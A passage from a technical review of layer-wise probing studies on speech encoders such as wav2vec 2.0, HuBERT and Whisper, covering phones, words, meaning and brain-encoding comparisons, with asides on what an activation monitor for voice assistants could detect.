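Most of these studies use phone or phoneme labels without testing which the network has learned. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) used the English words "peak", "speak" and "beak", for which the two kinds of label disagree. The "p" in "speak" lacks the puff of air that follows the "p" in "peak", so it sounds much like the "b" in "beak", but English speakers treat it as a "p". A phonetic classifier therefore has to group "speak" with "beak", and a phonemic classifier has to group it with "peak".

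They ran recordings of single words through HuBERT and trained both kinds of classifier on each layer for the pairs "p" and "b", "t" and "d", and "k" and "g". Both did very well within the first several convolutional layers, before any Transformer layer. That is far earlier than the phone peaks on the other maps, partly because the task is easier, with only a handful of sounds in fixed positions from one speaker.

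A HuBERT trained on audio other than speech also scored close to the ceiling, and one with random weights beat chance. Martin and colleagues therefore compressed the speech model's hidden states to 16 dimensions. They used control tasks to choose a size that kept enough detail to tell consonants from vowels but too little to identify the kind of sound several positions away. In this compressed form, the speech-trained HuBERT did better than the other two. The phonemic distinction was easier to read than the phonetic one in the late convolutional and early Transformer layers, but the gap narrowed in later layers.

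The study's design doesn't establish that HuBERT has abstract phonemes. Martin and colleagues added a third class of sounds that also follow "s", so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting the "s" in "speak". But a linear classifier can still succeed by adding up three phonetic cues: a puff of air, a preceding "s", and whether the sound is a "p"-like stop. The results give another reason for caution, because the untrained and non-speech networks did better on the phonemic task than on the phonetic one. The researchers expected the opposite and suspect that the speaker's own pronunciation interfered. The study is good evidence that fine distinctions between speech sounds are available very early in the network, but whether any layer holds phonemes as such remains open.

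### Where in a word its identity can be read

Reading a word from a speech encoder requires choosing positions as well as a layer, because a word spans many positions. wav2vec 2.0 produces one vector every 20 milliseconds, so the word "bank", spoken in 300 milliseconds, spans 15 vectors. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, tested which of a word's vectors identify it. They took about 7,000 spoken examples of 500 words and represented each example by a single vector, by the average over one quarter of the word, or by the average over the whole word.

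The single vector at the centre of a word correlated with the word's identity about as well as the average over the whole word, and so did the second and third quarters of the word. This held in all ten models tested. The correlation was lower at the edges of a word, which is a problem for a monitor that samples at fixed intervals if a sample falls between two words.

In a second test, which required no trained projection, the researchers used the angle between the vectors of two spoken words to judge whether they were the same word. The useful part of the word was closer to its beginning than in the first test, and for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT the second quarter of the word alone worked better than the whole word. The models differed widely on this test, despite similar correlations with word identity. Adding a small recurrent network that processed the vectors in order removed most of the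 difference. Average precision reached 0.93 with layer 8 of wav2vec 2.0, 0.94 with layer 9 of HuBERT and 0.95 with layer 10 of WavLM, compared with 0.84 for an earlier system that used spectrogram features. So wav2vec 2.0 does encode word identity, but spreads it over time in a way that simple averaging captures poorly.

Pasad and colleagues also found that information about how a word sounds peaks at lower layers than information about its grammar and meaning. For the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0, they placed all these peaks between layers 8 and 11, whereas the 2021 study had put word identity at layers 12 to 18. The two studies used different measures and labels, and the gap of several layers between their results roughly indicates how precisely anyone can locate a word in this network.

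### Nine levels of structure in Dutch

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English, and each study covers only a few properties. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six 12-layer models on the same 831 hours of Dutch conversation, interviews, news and read speech. They trained two wav2vec 2.0 models, two HuBERT models taken after the first round of training and two taken after the second. They then measured nine levels of structure in every layer, from acoustics through phones, syllables and word forms to meaning and grammar. The baseline was a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on recordings without speech.

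In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, information about acoustics, phones and syllables peaked in that order at successively later layers. Most properties of words and sentences peaked together at layer 7, with no stage for word forms followed by one for grammar. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that the length of a unit affects where it peaks more than how abstract it is.

Second-round HuBERT departs from the expected order. Phones, syllables and word forms stayed readable up to the last layers, while more abstract properties peaked below those layers and dropped off at the top. The top layers of this network are therefore the wrong place to look for meaning. The result fits the explanation by training target, since the labels came from a layer in which phones and syllables were the clearest structure.

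A model can represent information better than the layer that supplied its training targets, though. Second-round HuBERT was trained on labels from the sixth layer of the first-round model, where parts of speech were no more readable than in the non-speech baseline. It still represented parts of speech better than any layer of the first-round model did.

The levels also emerged at different times during training. In wav2vec 2.0, the match with acoustics rose steeply over the first 10,000 steps and then held steady. Most linguistic measures first exceeded the baseline at around 10,000 steps, but parts of speech did so at about 25,000 and sentence structure at about 50,000. The positions of the peaks hardly changed after 50,000 steps. All the test recordings came from one male audiobook reader, so differences between voices could not confound the results, but it is unclear how well the layer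 positions hold for other speakers.

### Whisper's encoder and Conformers

Whisper's encoder was never trained to reconstruct its input, so its late layers should not become more similar to the input again. Pasad's doctoral thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), confirms this with the canonical correlation method used in the earlier studies. Similarity to the input kept falling through the last layer. Phone information peaked at an intermediate layer and then declined slightly, while word identity rose steadily and was highest in the last layer. Whisper's decoder writes text in pieces of words, so it can use word information from the encoder and has little need for individual phones.

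*Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compares the two kinds of encoder at the same size, 12 layers each, on recordings of African American English, in which speakers often drop the final consonant of words such as "test". In one experiment, the researchers took words whose final "t" or "d" had been dropped after an "n", and trained a small neural network to predict from the remaining "n" whether the word's full form ends in "nt" or "nd". They then tested the network on full pronunciations by other speakers. Accuracy peaked around layer 9 in both encoders, at 93.5% for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper. It dropped sharply after layer 10 in wav2vec 2.0, but declined moderately and levelled off in Whisper.

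Mojarad and Tang interpret the high scores as evidence that the encoders restore the missing consonant. But they separated the training and test data only by speaker, not by word, so the classifier may have recognised "and" or "want" and predicted the ending from that. Either way, the information is better preserved at the top of Whisper than at the top of wav2vec 2.0.

Whisper's upper layers still carry acoustic information. Glazer and colleagues trained probes to separate clean recordings from noisy or otherwise difficult ones, and the most accurate probe, at 90.0%, used layer 27 of the encoder's 32 layers. It is fair to say that early layers carry the acoustics if that means pitch and the fine spectrum of a sound, but not if it means a property of the whole recording, such as background noise.

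*Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 encoders. Seven are Conformers, which add convolutions inside each Transformer block to pick up local patterns, and the other 17 are plain Transformers. Phoneme categories were most readable, on average, 21% of the way through the Conformers and 49% of the way through the plain Transformers. Roll and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture.

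For phonemes, the contrast between Transformers and Conformers may be due as much to Whisper's training as to the Transformers' lack of convolutions. In Roll and colleagues' figures for individual models, 12 of the 17 Transformers are versions of Whisper, and these average 0.57. The four self-supervised Transformers average 0.17, which is earlier than the Conformers. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that Whisper's training delays some properties, but maintain that the architectural pattern holds without it.

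Roll and colleagues also directly contradict the earlier maps, putting the phoneme peak at a relative depth of 0.01 in the large wav2vec 2.0 and at 0, before the first Transformer layer, in the large HuBERT. They note that the convolutional layers, which come before their count begins, may already extract local patterns. That agrees with what Martin and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain why others see phones become more readable in higher layers. The peak also varies a great deal between similar models. It is at 0.25 in the original large Whisper and at 0.80 in the second version, which has the same architecture. For an assistant built on Whisper, the literature supports looking for words near the top of the encoder, but it doesn't establish which layer to use for phones. A developer who needs to know would need to measure it on their own encoder.

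The table below collects the main results. The studies used different measures, so the rows can be compared for position but not for strength.

| Property | Encoder and number of layers | Peak layers | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pitch | wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, 12 | 1 | 0.08 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Phones | wav2vec 2.0, 12 | 6–7 | 0.50–0.58 | Pasad and colleagues, 2021 |
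| Phones | wav2vec 2.0, 24 | 11 and 18–19 | 0.46 and 0.75–0.79 | Pasad and colleagues, 2021 |
| Phonemes | HuBERT, first round, 12 | 5 | 0.42 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Phonemes | HuBERT, second round, 12 | 7–10 | 0.58–0.83 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Phonemes | Whisper, 12 versions | varies | 0.25–0.80 | Roll and colleagues |
| Word identity | wav2vec 2.0, 24 | 12–18 | 0.50–0.75 | Pasad and colleagues, 2021 |
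| Word identity | HuBERT, first round, 12 | 6–7 | 0.50–0.58 | Huo and Dunbar |
| Word identity | HuBERT, second round, 12 | 9 | 0.75 | Huo and Dunbar |
| Word identity | Whisper small (12) and medium (24) | last | 1.00 | *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* |
| Word and sentence properties | wav2vec 2.0, Dutch, 12 | 7 | 0.58 | de Heer Kloots and colleagues |

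## Do speech encoders represent meaning, or only the form of words?

A speech encoder might place the word "sofa" near "couch", which means the same thing, or near "soda", which sounds similar. A probe could identify the word in either case, so the layer-by-layer results for word identity don't show which arrangement an encoder uses. The evidence suggests that encoders trained on audio alone arrange words by sound. Encoders also trained to translate speech represent some meaning in their last layers, but nobody has shown that it is detailed enough to reveal what a speaker intends.

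### Near-homophones against synonyms

Choi and colleagues tested the two arrangements directly. They took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. To find near-homophones, they counted the phonemes that must change to turn one word into another and divided by the number of phonemes in the longer word. "Mind" becomes "mound" when one of its four phonemes changes, so the distance between them is 0.25. They classed pairs at 0.4 or below as near-homophones, and only about one random pair in a thousand is that close.

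They then cut single words out of audiobooks and ran each one through an encoder by itself, so that neighbouring words couldn't affect the result. They averaged the hidden states for each word and measured the cosine similarity of each pair. Random pairs were the baseline, because even unrelated words can have a raw similarity close to 1.

In all six models, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, representations of near-homophones were more similar than those of synonyms at every layer. Synonyms were more similar than random pairs, so the models represented some meaning. But no layer specialised in meaning, and the layers that brought synonyms closest together did the same for near-homophones.

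Clusters of hidden states suggest the same conclusion. In *From Words to Waves*, Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues grouped the word vectors from each of several models into 600 clusters. One cluster from the text model BERT contained nationalities and ethnicities. Clusters from the speech model HuBERT included names that start with a "j" sound and names that end like "Washington".

A homophone test has also cast doubt on a published result from Speech2Vec, a model meant to learn word meanings from audio. *Homophone Reveals the Truth* (2022) tested the model's released vectors on 307 pairs of words with the same pronunciation. The model received each spoken word without context, so it could not tell these words apart and should have given them nearly identical vectors. Instead, their vectors were less similar than those of random word pairs. The paper suggests that the vectors came from a text model.

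### "Semantic" tokens are mostly phonetic

Distances between vectors matter most in speech tokenizers, which replace each short stretch of sound with numbered units from fixed lists called codebooks. Usually, the first codebook gives a rough approximation and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. Researchers commonly call units derived from self-supervised models "semantic tokens", to distinguish them from "acoustic tokens", which preserve the details of the sound.

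*Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the word-pair test to four tokenizers. EnCodec and DAC were trained only to reproduce sound. Mimi, which is part of the dialogue system Moshi, has a "semantic" first codebook trained to imitate WavLM. The MiMo tokenizer was trained on both speech recognition and sound reconstruction. All four preserved much more phonetic than semantic information, and in EnCodec and DAC, synonyms were often no closer together than random pairs of words.

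Similar-sounding words might have similar representations for acoustic reasons alone, so Shi and colleagues also used MRI recordings of people speaking. They measured the width of the airway from the lips to the larynx and correlated it with the tokenizers' output. Mimi's first codebook added substantial information about these movements, which suggests that training it to imitate WavLM made it encode pronunciation.

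They also compared speech with text using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities, with 1 as a perfect match. Between spoken words and their written forms, Mimi scored 0.329 and MiMo 0.122. Randomly shuffled pairs scored only 0.087 and 0.054 lower, so most of each score did not depend on matching spoken words to their own written forms. The test used vectors that the language model had not yet processed, so its layers could still make the speech and text vectors more similar.

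Some researchers have stopped calling these tokens "semantic". *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) calls tokens from self-supervised and recognition encoders "phonetic", and *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) examines how Mimi's first codebook relates to phonemes.

### A weak signal can still be readable

Huo and Dunbar (2026) raise the main objection to the word-pair test in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* Cosine similarity counts every dimension, so irrelevant dimensions can mask information that a few others encode precisely. Suppose 95 dimensions of a vector encoded sound and five encoded meaning. Synonyms would agree on only five dimensions and look almost unrelated, yet a linear probe could read those five and group the synonyms without error.

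*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that speaker labels could be decoded from the top layers of a model tuned for speech recognition, although speaker identity accounted for very little of what those layers contained. A tokenizer generally picks the nearest codebook entry, so it tends to keep whatever most affects the distances to those entries. A probe on continuous hidden states can use much weaker signals, so Choi and colleagues' result is stronger evidence about tokens than about what an activation monitor could find.

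Huo and Dunbar looked for word information that doesn't depend on phonemes. From the hidden state for each 20-millisecond slice of speech, they subtracted roughly the average hidden state of the phoneme being spoken. At HuBERT's ninth layer, this cut a phoneme probe's accuracy from 86% to 28% but barely lowered the accuracy of a word-identity probe. The word probe had scored a little over 90% at its best layers, with a vocabulary of more than 8,000 words. Subtracting sequences of three phonemes lowered word accuracy more, but probes at the best layers still identified words of three to six phonemes well above the baselines.

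Huo and Dunbar conclude that each slice carries something like a label for the whole word. They don't call this meaning, because the labels for "sofa" and "couch" could have nothing in common. They also removed at most three phonemes at a time, so the label might still depend on sounds further away.

### Kettles, hammers and grammar

Minimal pairs test meaning more directly. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single word or word ending, only one of which is acceptable. In a pair that tests meaning, both sentences are grammatical, but "A kettle is used for boiling" is acceptable and "A hammer is used for boiling" is not. Other pairs test grammar, such as "The hospital appreciates Claire" and "The hospitals appreciates Claire".

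In *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a synthesiser to read 116,300 minimal pairs of sentences aloud and ran the recordings through 16 encoders. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states over each sentence and trained a linear probe to label the sentence acceptable or unacceptable. Guessing would score 50%.

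The kettle sentence is a demanding test for this kind of probe. If each hidden state represented only its own word, the average would be much like a list of words, and a linear probe could only add up a score for each word. The probe could detect that boiling goes with kettles and not with hammers only if the encoder had already combined the words.

Probes decoded grammatical contrasts about 20 percentage points more accurately than conceptual ones. Self-supervised encoders exceeded 90% on syntax and reached 80 to 90% on word endings, but conceptual accuracy peaked at around 65% across all the encoders. A detector with that accuracy would get about one sentence in three wrong. The conceptual contrast was also weak at individual moments within a second of the word that differed, so averaging didn't hide a brief, strong signal.

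The type of encoder affected the last layers most. In self-supervised encoders, accuracy peaked in the middle or upper layers and fell sharply at the end. In recognition encoders and those taken from the audio language models Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it levelled off or kept rising. The contrast is less tidy after a correction for what untrained networks can do:

$$\text{score} = \text{Acc}_{\text{trained}} \left(1 + \frac{0.5 - \text{Acc}_{\text{untrained}}}{0.5}\right)$$

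This score still rose up to the top layer in Whisper and the Qwen encoders, but it dropped near the end in other encoders tuned for recognition. This suggests that Whisper-style encoders keep this information through the top layer. Most of the information is about grammar, since conceptual accuracy was low at every layer.

The 20-point gap probably exaggerates the difference between grammar and meaning, because untrained networks scored above chance on syntax but close to chance on concepts. If a trained encoder scored 90% and its untrained version 60%, correcting for the untrained score would reduce the 90% to 72%. A probe may also be able to pass some grammatical tests by detecting a single word. In one example, Suzanne "has really joked around" is acceptable and Suzanne "has ever joked around" is not. If "ever" appears only in the unacceptable sentences throughout that test, the probe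 needs only to detect that word.

Text models also do better on grammar than on concepts. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) found this gap in Llama and Qwen models, using the same collections of English pairs. The gap alone is therefore not evidence that speech encoders are unusually poor at representing meaning. The speech encoders' low conceptual score is more informative, although it comes from English sentences in one clean synthetic voice.

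### Meaning shared across languages

Translation can separate meaning from sound, because the German and Japanese versions of a sentence usually sound nothing alike. In *Wave to Interlingua*, Abdullah, Shaik and Klakow studied a 24-layer self-supervised encoder further trained to translate speech from 21 languages into English. They took a spoken sentence in one language, found the recording in another language with the nearest average hidden state, and checked whether it was the translation. This test uses no trained probe that could learn a shortcut.

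The original self-supervised encoder did very badly, even though it had trained on many languages. The translation version was no better through layer 8, but it did better from layer 9 onward. It improved substantially again in the adapter, a small network that passes the encoder's output to the decoder.

A linear probe could identify the language being spoken from the encoder's hidden states with 88.6% accuracy, and recordings tended to cluster by language. The search succeeded because it considered only recordings in the target language. Abdullah and colleagues describe the result as a shared semantic subspace within hidden states that remain organised mainly by language.

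However, the search worked better for related languages, such as Catalan and French, than for unrelated ones, such as Russian and French. Related languages share many similar-sounding words, and names sound alike in almost every language. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about riding a boda-boda around Goma for 500 Congolese francs. A system could match the English and Chinese versions of this sentence from "boda-boda" and "Goma" alone.

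Shim and colleagues paired English, French and German with Chinese and Japanese, then removed sentences that contained names, likely loanwords or similar-sounding units of measurement. This left only 67 to 108 of the 427 sentences for each language pair. Whisper's accuracy fell without these cues but remained far above chance in the final encoder layers, so shared names evidently don't explain all of its success. An earlier study, *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Speech Translation* (2024), had found that Whisper's last encoder layer performed best on this task.

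This is the best evidence that a speech encoder can represent meaning, but the test is coarse. Shim and colleagues matched each slice of one recording to the most similar slice of the other, wherever it came in the sentence, and averaged the results. Finding the right sentence among about a hundred this way may require only the gist. The task doesn't test whether the encoder distinguishes "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog".

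### Why the kind of text matters

The training objectives explain much of this pattern. A self-supervised model has to predict hidden sound, and the shared meaning of "sofa" and "couch" is little help in predicting which word fills a gap. A model trained to transcribe speech must also distinguish the two words. But when a model is trained to translate into English, the German "Hund", the French "chien" and the Spanish "perro" can all be translated as "dog", so decoding is easier if the encoder represents them similarly.

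On this account, training on transcripts alone should do little to help encoders represent meaning, and the results largely agree. In a study by He and colleagues, self-supervised encoders did at least as well as recognition encoders at every linguistic level, including concepts. Recognition training also left MiMo's spoken words poorly aligned with text. The most direct comparison comes from Shim and colleagues, who tested two openly documented Whisper-style models of similar size, only one of which was trained to translate. The model with translation training was much better at matching sentences across languages in its final layers. The model without it did poorly, but still beat chance when allowed ten guesses.

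The difference also appears in complete assistants. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) looked up the entry in the language model's vocabulary nearest to each vector that leaves the connector. In an example sentence, the French for "he died in Osaka on Tuesday", the nearest entry for "mort" (dead) was "die", and the nearest for "mardi" (Tuesday) was "Sunday", which is a day of the week but the wrong one.

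SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which both use Whisper encoders, often produced English translations or related words like these, even for languages that the assistants didn't support. Phi-4-Multimodal, whose encoder was trained only on speech recognition, tended to produce spellings of the sound. For the French "mari" (husband), the nearest entries included "aris" and "ari". Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suspect that translation training causes the difference, but Phi-4's encoder also has a different architecture, and its training data is undisclosed. Their method could interpret at most about half of the words, so a connector may carry much more than these examples show.

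### Context inside recognition encoders

Glazer and colleagues traced mistakes such as writing "white rice" for "white lice" largely to Whisper's encoder. Qwen2-Audio made such mistakes more often, in 251 of 700 cases. Disrupting its encoder corrected 171 of them, so the expected word already affects the sound representation before the language model receives it. Glazer and colleagues call this a semantic bias, though the encoder may only have learned which words usually occur together.

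The accuracy of the paper's category probes began to rise around layers 18 to 21 of Whisper's 32 encoder layers and was highest in the last layer. This trend across layers is more convincing than any single score, because the paper's pair counts are inconsistent and its test sets seem small. Eleven categories form 55 pairs, but the paper gives the number as 66 in one place and 47 in another. Scores such as 96.7% and 93.3% suggest about 30 test words per pair, so one word could change a score by more than three points. All the words also came from one synthetic voice.

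A transcript from Glazer and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether an encoder captured meaning or a language model guessed it. A Spanish speaker describes horrible thoughts of death and of "sudarios" (shrouds) covered in blood. When the researchers passed the output of encoder layer 30 to Qwen2-Audio's language model, it wrote "sufrimiento" (suffering) instead of "sudarios". The encoder might have captured the grim topic before the exact word. But the two words begin with the same sounds, so the language model could also have completed the phrase from a fragment.

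Shim and colleagues found a related effect in Javanese, which Whisper doesn't explicitly support. Whisper's transcripts contained many Indonesian words when it used the final encoder layer. Using layer 29 instead gave spellings closer to what the speaker said and cut the character error rate from 41.3% to 36.1%. A monitor at the final encoder layer may therefore detect the word that the assistant is likely to act on, even where the speaker said something else. A slightly earlier layer may be more faithful for checking what the speaker said.

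### Keywords, topic and intent

A detector that reads only the encoder should be able to find keywords. Probes identify words well in both self-supervised encoders and Whisper if they read a suitable layer. Huo and Dunbar's figure of just over 90% is probably optimistic for a product, because it comes from clean audiobook recordings and they don't say whether slices of the same spoken word could appear in both the training and test data.

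A monitor could also reasonably target topic, especially if it reads the last layers of an encoder trained on translation. The cross-language results show that such an encoder captures the gist of a sentence without relying on shared sounds. A topic detector on a self-supervised encoder would depend more on recognising particular words, and might miss a harmful request phrased in words absent from its training data.

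Developers can also train the whole encoder for a task instead of reading a frozen layer. Ersoy and colleagues compared HuBERT and BERT models trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, which HuBERT received as synthetic speech. HuBERT identified 93.3% of positive sentences and 87.5% of negative ones, compared with 95.0% and 93.2% for BERT. HuBERT's accuracy is high enough to be useful, but single words often reveal sentiment, and training the encoder may change the output it passes to the rest of the assistant.

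Choi and colleagues found, however, that word counts predicted the intent of spoken commands as well as or better than speech encoders in almost every test, including versions designed to reduce repeated phrases. A convincing test would use commands such as "Unlock the door but not the window" and "Unlock the window but not the door". Both have the same word counts, so a detector could tell them apart only by capturing how the words combine. The 65% ceiling on conceptual pairs gives little reason to expect a frozen encoder to do this reliably.

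Even a better speech encoder couldn't resolve requests whose meaning depends on context it doesn't receive. In an assistant like Qwen2-Audio, the encoder processes only the recording, while the language model also receives written instructions and the earlier conversation. In the request "Send it to her", "it" might be a birthday photo or a stolen password. A monitor can detect the words and the tone of voice from the encoder's hidden states, but it can't determine what "it" refers to if that information is only in an earlier message. For requests like this, a monitor has to read the language model.

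## Do model layers line up with the brain's speech hierarchy?

Most of the tests so far depend on labels researchers chose in advance, such as phones, synonyms or acceptable sentences. Brain recordings offer a check without such labels. Neuroscientists know roughly which parts of the brain respond to the acoustics of speech and which respond to words and sentences. If a layer predicts activity in a language area, it may hold the kind of information that area processes.

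Studies of this kind find a rough order in which early layers of speech encoders tend to fit areas near the start of the auditory pathway and later layers areas further along. But primary auditory cortex doesn't fit this order in the most detailed recordings, and the clearest match with language areas came from a network that was given a transcript.

### From the ear to the language areas

Sound reaches the brain through the auditory nerve, which runs from the inner ear to the brainstem. The signal passes through the inferior colliculus, a relay in the midbrain, and then through another relay in the thalamus to primary auditory cortex, which lies on Heschl's gyrus, a small ridge inside the deep groove above the temporal lobe. The superior temporal gyrus, the ridge along the top of the temporal lobe's outer surface, comes next and responds to the phonetic features of speech. In the standard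 account, signals then travel through successive areas and reach the frontal lobe last. *Parallel encoding of speech in human frontal and temporal lobes* (Hullett, Leonard and colleagues, 2025) describes this account and then challenges it. The wider language areas include the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, and the angular gyrus further back, which neuroscientists associate with word meaning.

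Areas further along the pathway also draw on longer stretches of sound. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the nerve and midbrain respond mostly to the latest 100 milliseconds, primary auditory cortex to about 200, and parts of the superior temporal gyrus to 300 or more. If "bank" lasts 300 milliseconds, only those parts of the superior temporal gyrus have a window long enough to cover the whole word. The later layers of a speech encoder also tend to use more context, which is one reason to expect the layers to match the pathway.

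### What fMRI and ECoG measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the slow changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. After a burst of activity, the signal takes three to four seconds to peak and another four to six to fade, according to *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026). In the fMRI studies of continuous speech described below, the scanner took one image every two seconds, so all of "Which bank is closest?" would fit within the time of one image. However, fMRI covers the whole brain, divided into small cubes called voxels, and researchers can scan healthy volunteers for many hours.

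Electrocorticography (ECoG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes that surgeons place directly on its surface, for example to find the source of epileptic seizures. It can pick up changes that happen within milliseconds. Researchers usually use the strength of oscillations above about 70 cycles a second as a measure of how active the nearby neurons are. Li and colleagues kept 100 measurements a second, so the 1.2-second question about the bank would give 120.

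ECoG studies have few participants, and doctors put the electrodes where treatment requires them. An ordinary grid on the brain's outer surface also doesn't reach primary auditory cortex, which lies inside a groove. Trébuchon, Alario and Liégeois-Chauvel (2021), in *Functional Topography of Auditory Areas*, argue that distinguishing the subdivisions of primary auditory cortex requires electrodes inserted deep into the brain. Four of Li and colleagues' patients had an extra grid inside the groove, on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, but the study still had only 81 electrodes in primary auditory cortex, compared with 472 in the superior temporal gyrus.

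### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's hidden states. It works much like a linear probe, but predicts the activity of a voxel or electrode instead of a phone label. Researchers play the same recording to a person and a speech encoder, and store the hidden states of one of the encoder's layers. For HuBERT, these are about 50 vectors per second of audio, each with 768 numbers.

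Researchers then align the hidden states in time with the brain recording. For fMRI, they reduce the hidden states to one vector per brain image and allow for the delay in the blood response. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) smoothed the hidden states with a standard curve for that response. *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (Vaidya, Jain and Huth, 2022) included the hidden states at four delays in a regression, which fitted the best weighting for each voxel. For ECoG, Li and colleagues used a window of up to 400 milliseconds before each measurement.

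The third step is to fit the regression. If $x_t$ holds the aligned hidden states at time $t$ and $y_t$ is the activity at one voxel or electrode, ridge regression chooses the weights

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{t} \left(y_t - x_t^{\top}\beta\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. The regression needs this penalty because brain data are scarce. In the 2022 study by Vaidya and colleagues, 768 dimensions at four delays make 3,072 weights for every voxel, but the 5.4 hours of training stories produced only about 9,700 brain images. Without a penalty, the regression would fit a lot of noise. Researchers set the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by trying several values on data not used in the final test.

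Finally, the regression predicts the response to speech that it wasn't fitted on, and the score is the correlation between prediction and measurement:

$$r = \mathrm{corr}\left(y_{\mathrm{test}},\ X_{\mathrm{test}}\hat{\beta}\right)$$

Vaidya and colleagues tested their regression on a ten-minute story that they had left out of the fitting. Holding out a continuous stretch is important because neighbouring moments resemble each other. A regression tested on randomly chosen moments could score well by interpolating between the moments just before and after. Repeating the procedure for each layer shows which layer best predicts each part of the brain.

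Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. Researchers can estimate the highest score any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, by playing the same speech several times and measuring how consistent the responses are. In Millet and colleagues' study, wav2vec 2.0 reached 19% of the ceiling on average and up to 74% around Heschl's gyrus, so most of the predictable activity outside auditory cortex remained unexplained.

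A Transformer can also use sound that the listener hasn't heard yet. Vaidya and colleagues prevented this in 2022 by sliding a 64-second window along the recording and keeping only the hidden state at the end of each window. Li and colleagues let their networks look ahead and acknowledge that this complicates any analysis of precise timing.

### HuBERT along the auditory pathway

Li and colleagues studied more of the speech pathway than the other studies here. They recorded nine English-speaking patients listening to short English sentences (599 according to the paper's results section, 499 according to its methods). They tested five networks: HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, a wav2vec 2.0 further trained for speech recognition, a network of the same design trained only for recognition, and an older recogniser called Deep Speech 2.

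Their baseline was a regression on 208 hand-built features covering the spectrogram, pitch, loudness changes and phonetic categories. They divided the share of variation each layer explained by the baseline's share. If the baseline explained 20% at some electrode, a gain of 23% would mean the layer explained 24.6%. The table gives the results for HuBERT, which has 12 Transformer layers.

| Area | Signal | Best layer | Average gain over the baseline |
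|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | Simulation of 50 neurons | 1 | 39.9% |
| Midbrain | Simulation of 100 neurons | 1 | 76.3% |
| Primary auditory cortex | 53 electrodes | 1, with no clear difference between layers | 3.4%, not significant |
| Superior temporal gyrus | 144 electrodes | 10 | 23.0% |

Li and colleagues ran the sentences through mathematical models of neurons in the auditory nerve and midbrain instead of recording from real ones. The high scores show that HuBERT's first layer computes something close to what these models compute, but they aren't direct evidence about living neurons.

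Layer 10 also stands out less than the table suggests. At the 83 electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus that kept responding throughout a sentence, layers 6 to 12 did not differ significantly. At the other 61, which responded mainly when a sentence began, layer 5 scored highest, but only the first Transformer layer was significantly worse. The recordings support a preference for the upper half of the network at some sites, but not for any single layer.

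Phonetic information seems to account for part of this preference. Li and colleagues measured the share of variation in each layer's hidden states that only phonetic features could explain. This share peaked at layer 11, and across layers it correlated at 0.77 with how well the layer predicted the superior temporal gyrus. Layers that attended more to the preceding phonemes and syllables also predicted this area better. In a network with random weights, this attention did not increase with depth, so the increase must come from training.

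A comparison of languages shows that the match goes beyond general acoustics. A HuBERT trained on English predicted activity in English speakers' superior temporal gyrus better when they listened to English than to Mandarin, and the gap grew from the convolutional layers to layer 10. For three Mandarin speakers, a HuBERT trained on Mandarin predicted responses to Mandarin better than responses to English. A regression on the spectrogram alone predicted responses to both languages about equally well. But in each comparison, the language with lower scores was foreign to both the network and the listeners, so the lower scores could come from the network's unfamiliarity with the language or the listeners'.

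Primary auditory cortex is the main exception. If the brain and HuBERT went through the same stages in the same order, the layer that best predicts this area should fall between the best layers for the midbrain (layer 1) and the superior temporal gyrus (layer 10). Instead, all the Transformer layers predicted it about equally well, and none significantly improved on the hand-built features. Across the types of network Li and colleagues compared, average results for this area ranged from 3.5% below the baseline to 11.4% above it.

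Li and colleagues also found that further training for speech recognition did not improve the overall match with the superior temporal gyrus and made the deep layers' predictions worse. So the layer numbers for HuBERT may not apply to the encoders in most voice assistants, which are trained for speech recognition.

### The order of layers in fMRI

fMRI produces a tidier map. Millet and colleagues combined scans of 412 English, French and Mandarin speakers who had listened to audiobooks in their own language. They trained wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on about 600 hours of speech in each language. The first Transformer layers best predicted the auditory cortex around Heschl's gyrus, while deeper layers best predicted the inferior frontal gyrus and the superior temporal sulcus, the groove below the superior temporal gyrus. This is an average over many people, and Millet and colleagues caution that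 it could hide sharper divisions within individual brains.

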